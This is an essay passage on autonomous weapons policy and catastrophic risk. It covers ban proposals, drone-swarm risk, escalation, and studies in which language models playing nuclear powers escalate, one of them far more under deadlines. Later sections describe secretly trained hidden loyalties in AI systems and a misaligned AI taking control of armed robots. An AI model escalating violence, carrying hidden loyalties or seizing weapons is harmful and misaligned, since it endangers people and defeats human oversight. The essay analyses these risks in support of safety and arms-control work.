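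Russell accepts that no treaty would stop people from building a few dozen drones in a garage. He expects terrorists to do this, and thinks an attack with 20 or 30 drones on a football stadium could kill ten times as many people as a typical truck bomb. But wiping out a city would take factories. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he compared the problem with chemical weapons, whose recipes anyone can find online. He thinks the treaty against them works because it keeps large quantities off the market. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he proposed inspections for drones like those under the chemical weapons treaty. He argued that without a ban, terrorists who now buy assault rifles would buy swarms instead.

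This is a good answer to the claim that a ban is pointless because the technology is already everywhere. It also turns Scharre's first assumption into an argument for a ban. If governments really don't want to mass-produce such devices, they would lose little by promising not to.

Scharre's argument about defences is stronger. He told Breaking Defense that jamming, microwaves, nets and other drones can all stop small drones, and that governments will spend more on such measures as the threat grows. But Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, also pointed to 13 homemade drones that an armed group had just launched at a Russian air base in Syria, and predicted larger attacks with more autonomy. He did not expect such groups to launch attacks large enough to cause mass destruction.

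The war in Ukraine has since given both men some support. Choussat (2026), who shares Russell's fear, writes that three quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets, but that drones have still been strategically decisive. Many defences work by cutting the radio link or the satellite signal, which gives armies a reason to build drones that need neither. Scharre was right that countermeasures would appear, but some of them encourage the autonomy that worries Russell. A commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* thought that trucks and shipping containers were the serious danger, since air defences can shoot down a large aircraft carrying drones. Even so, the commenter expected border controls to improve. Nobody has yet carried out a container attack of the kind Russell described, so it is not known how many of a million drones would get through.

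### A ban on small weapons only

By 2019 the talks in Geneva were stuck, and Tegmark invited a small group to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. The group included supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, with backgrounds in AI, the military, arms control and diplomacy. After some fruitless debate, they considered a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and a minimum explosive payload for autonomous weapons. This would rule out small antipersonnel drones but leave the major powers free to develop autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 was a precedent. It banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams, and states still observe it, at least approximately.

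The proposed weight limit closely fits Russell's argument about mass destruction. He told Breaking Defense that he was "not too worried about vast autonomous swarms of battle tanks", because a tank costs about $9 million and there are much cheaper ways to flatten a city. But the limit fits badly with ICRAC's position. ICRAC had demanded a total ban since 2014, and it objects to a machine deciding to kill a soldier whatever the machine weighs. Even the two-tier approach that ICRAC accepted in 2025 separates weapons by type of target, regardless of their size. Nor would a weight limit create the binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force that the ICRAC member Frank Sauer argues for in *Stepping back from the brink*.

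Russell thinks a limited ban would be better than nothing, but that it would in effect concede that machines may decide whom to kill. He also thinks manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons and a black market would probably grow. He believes the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. His main argument doesn't require a total ban, but he prefers one for reasons close to ICRAC's.

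Either kind of ban needs a way to detect violations, and Russell's proposal relies on hardware. He says inspecting the software is hopeless because an owner can make a human-controlled weapon autonomous by changing the code. He would therefore keep the firing circuit physically separate from the onboard computer, so that only a remote signal could fire the weapon. Inspectors would also compare the number of weapons with the number of human control stations. A country with a hundred million drones and five stations plainly does not intend people to control them. Russell admits that an owner could still put an AI system at the control station, though this would make the weapons slower and easier to jam.

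### Two problems, one diplomatic lesson

Russell is also one of the best-known researchers on the control of advanced AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that giving a very capable machine a fixed objective is dangerous because people cannot write down everything they care about. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it is doing something they don't want.

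That work would not solve the problem in *Slaughterbots*. A drone that does what the person who launched it wants is well aligned with its user, and that obedience makes it dangerous to its victims. Russell distinguishes the two dangers in this respect, and says that malicious, conscious machines have never been a real problem.

Russell connects the two causes through diplomacy. In the 2021 discussion with Kallenborn, he said that governments were wrong to see AI as a race for global dominance. He expects AGI to produce almost unlimited wealth, and one country could share AGI without losing its own copy. He thought that first agreeing not to race for autonomous weapons would help states avoid the larger race. Aguirre made a similar appeal to the existential-risk community in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*.

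Scharre, who disagreed with Russell about the film, largely agreed with him here. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he said that the stakes of autonomous weapons were "certainly not existential", unless somebody gave machines a role in launching nuclear weapons. But he thought almost any agreement would be useful practice, because the people who negotiated it would know each other when a more serious AI problem came up, as veterans of the landmine campaign did when they turned to killer robots. If the weapons talks are practice for governing AGI, their failure in November 2026 to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty was discouraging.

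### Shared grants and signatures

FLI had been paying for work on both problems since 2015. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that in July of that year it selected 37 research teams to receive about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. One team planned to map how people might build superintelligence, and another wanted to design agents that do not resist correction by their programmers. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*, records that Asaro received a grant, recommended at $116,974, for a project on law and policy for autonomous machines that break laws or cause harm.

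When a reporter asked about the grant, Asaro said that most people fear an AI that turns against them. He predicted that AI systems would be "largely indifferent to us" and could do great harm for that reason if people designed them badly (Stanford CIS, *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*). This is much closer to Bostrom's view than to Sharkey's, although Asaro was talking about legal responsibility rather than extinction.

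FLI also funded research on autonomous weapons by the political scientist Heather Roff. According to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, Roff wanted to find out what "meaningful human control" should mean in practice, since delegates kept using the phrase without defining it. She built a database of 284 weapons from the five largest arms-exporting countries and recorded whether each could navigate, identify targets, fire and so on without help.

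The same phrase appears in another project in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, with a very different purpose. Its author argued that human control over each decision becomes slow and expensive as AI improves, and proposed a system that acts as its operator would have acted if asked. That may be a sensible aim for an AI assistant, but in a weapon, a machine's prediction of the operator's decision would replace the human decision that ICRAC wants to protect.

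Three years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) committed its signatories not to take part in developing, making, trading or using these weapons. Gizmodo lists Russell, Walsh, Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among them, and Common Dreams adds Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and all three founders of DeepMind. People who were building advanced AI therefore supported the pledge, as did people who feared it. It has 5,218 signatures, compared with more than 134,000 for FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which Russell also signed. The pledge binds only its signatories, and no inspectors check that they keep it. Bengio hoped it would shame companies, as the landmine treaty had led American firms to stop making mines even though the United States never joined.

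### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

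Anthropic's reasons only partly overlap with ICRAC's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. His point about reliability is close to Sharkey's argument that the machines are not competent enough, and it has the weakness Russell identified, since better models could overcome the objection. ICRAC's argument from human dignity would still apply to those models.

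The FLI pledge had already warned that autonomous weapons would be most oppressive when combined with surveillance data, and Human Rights Watch argues that developing and using AI-based weapons would probably require mass surveillance. But Anthropic asked for Americans to be protected from surveillance, while ICRAC's main example in 2025 was the surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza.

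## Could military AI lead to a wider catastrophe?

In 2020 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, tried to persuade people who worry about existential risk to worry about autonomous weapons too. FLI had the strong impression that parts of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and funds much of the research on existential risk, were sceptical of the subject. Aguirre's post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, covers only machines that carry physical weapons, leaving out cyberweapons and software that helps people plan operations or find targets. He sorts the weapons by what they attack: people, crewed vehicles and buildings, or other autonomous weapons.

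Aguirre gives three reasons for concern. Cheap machines that hunt people could become weapons of mass destruction, as Russell also argues. Autonomous weapons of all kinds could start or widen wars, including nuclear ones. They are also, in his view, an early test of whether governments can control AGI. With both autonomous weapons and AGI, rivals feel pressure to race, and the danger shifts from incompetent early versions to competent later ones. Bodies that now discuss AI rules, such as the OECD, often leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the conflicts of national interest that would dominate a race for AGI. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons offered the easiest possible "win", since most AI researchers opposed them and no strong lobby wanted them.

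Some readers who replied online doubted that a treaty would help. One put the chance that AGI would come out of scientific or commercial work at more than 30%, and did not think treaties about warfare were the right tool for addressing that risk. The same reader saw little use in requiring a human in the loop if this meant someone in an office pressing "confirm" every time. Another complained that FLI assumed a good law must exist without showing what it was. This reader feared that if FLI used viral videos to campaign for a bad law, governments would trust it less when it later asked for rules on AGI.

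Aguirre answered that one agreement usually makes the next one easier. He added that armed forces will have some policy on these weapons whatever happens, and that a promise not to build the worst of them makes much more sense if other countries promise the same. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks having no treaty is neutral, but it does not show that any particular treaty would work. The point about commercial work has also held up, because private companies have built the most capable AI systems of 2026.

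### Could drone swarms kill everyone?

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin extends Russell's argument about mass destruction to the killing of all humans. He begins with a deliberately crude model of ten billion people, one self-destructing drone for each of them, and no defences. At 1 dollar per drone, the fleet would cost 10 billion dollars, less than the newest American aircraft carrier. At 500 dollars per drone, it would cost 5 trillion, nearly twice the world's military spending in 2024. These sums are only illustrative, because they leave out the cost of delivery and don't allow for drones that fail.

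Turchin assumes that no superpower would pay more than 100 billion dollars for such a weapon, which allows 10 dollars per drone. When he was writing, in 2018, the cheapest suitable drones cost about 30 dollars and flew for around ten minutes. Delivery would be harder still. If each drone weighed 100 grams, the fleet would weigh a million tonnes, and somebody would have to bring it within a kilometre or two of every person on Earth. He therefore concludes that swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only under four conditions:

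- AGI arrives late compared with progress in simpler AI and in manufacturing. Otherwise superintelligence comes first.
- Drones become extremely cheap, at less than 1 dollar each.
- Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
- The world's armed forces come to treat swarms as a strategic weapon for attacking civilians, as they might in a new world war.

Even then, extinction would require something like a mistaken command to attack all humans. Turchin puts the chance at about 1% but does not derive the figure. He thinks swarms are much more likely to add to the damage of a war also fought with nuclear and biological weapons. Rapid advances in general-purpose AI since 2018 have made the first condition harder to meet.

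A catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years. They do not expect swarms to reach it soon, because of cost and limits on production. Aguirre's figures suggest that swarms could. He assumes a drone costs $100 and succeeds half the time, then doubles the total to cover delivery, for a cost of $400 per death. A million deaths would then cost $400 million, which many governments could afford. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can make and deliver working weapons at Aguirre's prices. Nobody has done so yet, and Maas and colleagues note that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, particularly after early versions have accidents.

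### Could autonomous weapons start or widen a war?

A war can grow into a catastrophe that nobody wanted. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Even so, they expect governments that risk no soldiers to attack more often, as ICRAC's founders had feared, and better technology makes this problem worse. Small clashes between major powers could grow into large ones, and weaker countries that cannot hurt an invader on the battlefield may turn to terrorism.

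A position paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference argues that the danger of military AI making wars more frequent requires fewer assumptions about future technology than the danger from superintelligent AGI. This is true, since the machines need no superhuman abilities and several countries are already building them. But more frequent wars, though terrible, would not threaten humanity's survival unless one of them became nuclear.

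ICRAC's members have their own account of how military AI could lead to a wider catastrophe. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) draw on the Cold War, when analysts called a weapon destabilising if it gave governments in a crisis more reason to attack before they could check their information. Missiles with several warheads had this effect because they increased the fear of a first strike, and so the pressure to launch on warning, in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrived. An autonomous weapon gains its advantage by not waiting for an operator's command, which leaves people even less time.

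Aguirre adds that commanders want to know in advance what an autonomous weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict its behavior can exploit it. When such weapons fight each other, each side therefore has a reason to make its own less predictable as well as faster, and the clashes could escalate before anyone understood what was happening.

For this to lead to catastrophe, rival forces would have to let such machines meet in a crisis, people would have to fail to stop the fighting in time, and leaders would have to respond with much greater force. None of this has happened between major powers. Altmann and Sauer also mention that commanders may prefer to keep a person involved, because machines that react too fast for people to intervene might destroy their own side's forces.

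Aguirre argues that even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would be too much. Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines saves N lives in a conventional war but raises the probability of a nuclear war, which would kill M people, by an amount d. On average, the machines cause more deaths than they prevent if d is greater than N/M. If N is 50,000 and M is one billion, any increase of more than 0.005 percentage points is enough. The calculation shows how small an increase would outweigh the lives saved, but not that the risk would increase. Someone who believed that autonomous weapons deter war could use the same formula with a negative d.

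Maas and colleagues consider AI's link with nuclear weapons far more dangerous than swarms. They outline six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons could make escalation more likely. To give a hypothetical example of each kind of use, a warning system might report an attack that is not happening, a forged video might convince a president that an enemy is mobilising, or software might help one country find another's missile submarines, which would tempt the second country to fire the missiles before losing them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly disbelieved a computer's report of incoming American missiles. These dangers depend on people failing to question the machine, either because they have no time or because they have learned to trust it.

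### What happened in the simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models handle such a crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

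At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear moves only 25% of the time.

The effect of deadlines may be the most important finding for safety testers. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which goes up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought it safe. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

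Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the top of the scale. This rule randomly made between 5% and 15% of nuclear-level actions more violent. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, points out that both of GPT-5.2's games ended immediately, so the study could not show how the players would respond to learning that the escalation was unintended.

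The rules also favoured aggression, because the side that escalated further in each turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran a different game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), letting the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. Models playing two nuclear powers in a border dispute found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the models' choice of goals or their freedom in describing moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

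Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the training data is the cause instead. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Panda and Reddie also insist that games between models provide evidence about models and very little about how people would behave. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did include people, and Payne reports that it found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

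A simulation of this kind can show that a model's restraint depends on how someone frames the problem. It can't show how likely a nuclear war is, because that also depends on whether a real leader would ask a model for advice and follow it. Newer models have also replaced the three that Payne tested. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists and their use will grow.

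### Would an arms race put speed before safety?

In 2016 the US deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except perhaps where events move faster than people can react. He conceded that a rival might be more willing to do so, and that the United States would have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer quote this as an example of how an arms race can weaken a government's restraint. They expect many countries to join the race, because autonomous weapons need no uranium ore or centrifuges and much of the technology comes from civilian industry. The price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, for instance, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

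Such a race leads to disaster only if careful testing causes significant delays and governments would rather deploy an unreliable weapon than wait. Armed forces have some reason to resist, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target can endanger its own side. The connection with superintelligence is less direct, because governments would also have to rush testing when developing AGI, or push the companies building it to go faster. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe growing military use of civilian research, including weapons programmes at major Chinese universities, and in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon rejected the company's limits on how it may use a model. But companies were racing each other to build AGI independently of autonomous weapons, and a weapons treaty would not stop them.

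### Armies that cannot refuse

In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems did their work, a few people might be enough. A head of state could openly commission systems that obey only one person, or someone at a developer could secretly train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys.

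Aguirre noticed a dilemma for weapons designers. A weapon that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legitimate one, which is a small version of the general problem of controlling AI. But designing weapons that can never refuse removes an obstacle to atrocities.

A coup of this kind requires machines that can do most of an army's work, including guarding buildings and controlling crowds for weeks. It also requires a command system that a small group can take over before anyone else shuts it down. Drones that can only kill would help a dictator terrorise a country but not run it. Today's machines fall well short of doing most of an army's work, although the danger would grow gradually as they replaced more soldiers.

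A misaligned AI could use the same army. Turchin points out that Bostrom and others expect a superintelligence to invent its own means of attack, for example by designing new proteins. A weaker system might not have the time or ability to do this, so it would have more use for weapons that already exist. In a world full of armed robots, it would only need to take control of them, and the program that made them kill everyone could be a few lines long. This is the most direct connection between the two communities' fears, but it still requires an AI that would attack people and could break into military networks. The models in the 2026 test incidents got into company systems, which is far less than taking command of an army.

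### What a ban would leave open

The complete ban that ICRAC demanded in 2014 would be most effective against swarms and robot armies. Both require large stocks of weapons, and factories that make millions of drones are hard to hide. If the weapons don't exist, neither a general nor an AI can seize them. But the CCW covers armed conflict and explicitly excludes riots and similar disturbances, so a treaty with the same scope might not stop a government from using these weapons against protesters.

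The proposed compromises would close fewer routes to catastrophe. The weight limit that Tegmark's group discussed would deal with swarms. But neither the limit nor the two-tier approach would rule out the larger machines that major powers would send against each other in a crisis, and those machines matter most for accidental escalation. The supervision that ICRAC wants under the two-tier approach would help only if people could keep up with the fighting.

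No version of the ban under discussion would stop the people who advise presidents and generals from using AI. Yet Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the use of AI in nuclear command and communications the most serious long-term risk in the field. Ruhl (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, warns that campaigning for a formal ban neglects such strategic dangers, including people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president could follow a model's bad advice without breaking that agreement.

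A ban on armed machines would also not cover cyberweapons, which Aguirre set aside at the start. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes military AI programs that could copy themselves across networks and attack power, water or other essential services. Inspectors cannot count copies of a program hidden on other people's computers the way they can count drones in a warehouse. The paper therefore recommends limiting the spread of such programs, using AI to defend against them, and ensuring that essential services can run without digital systems.
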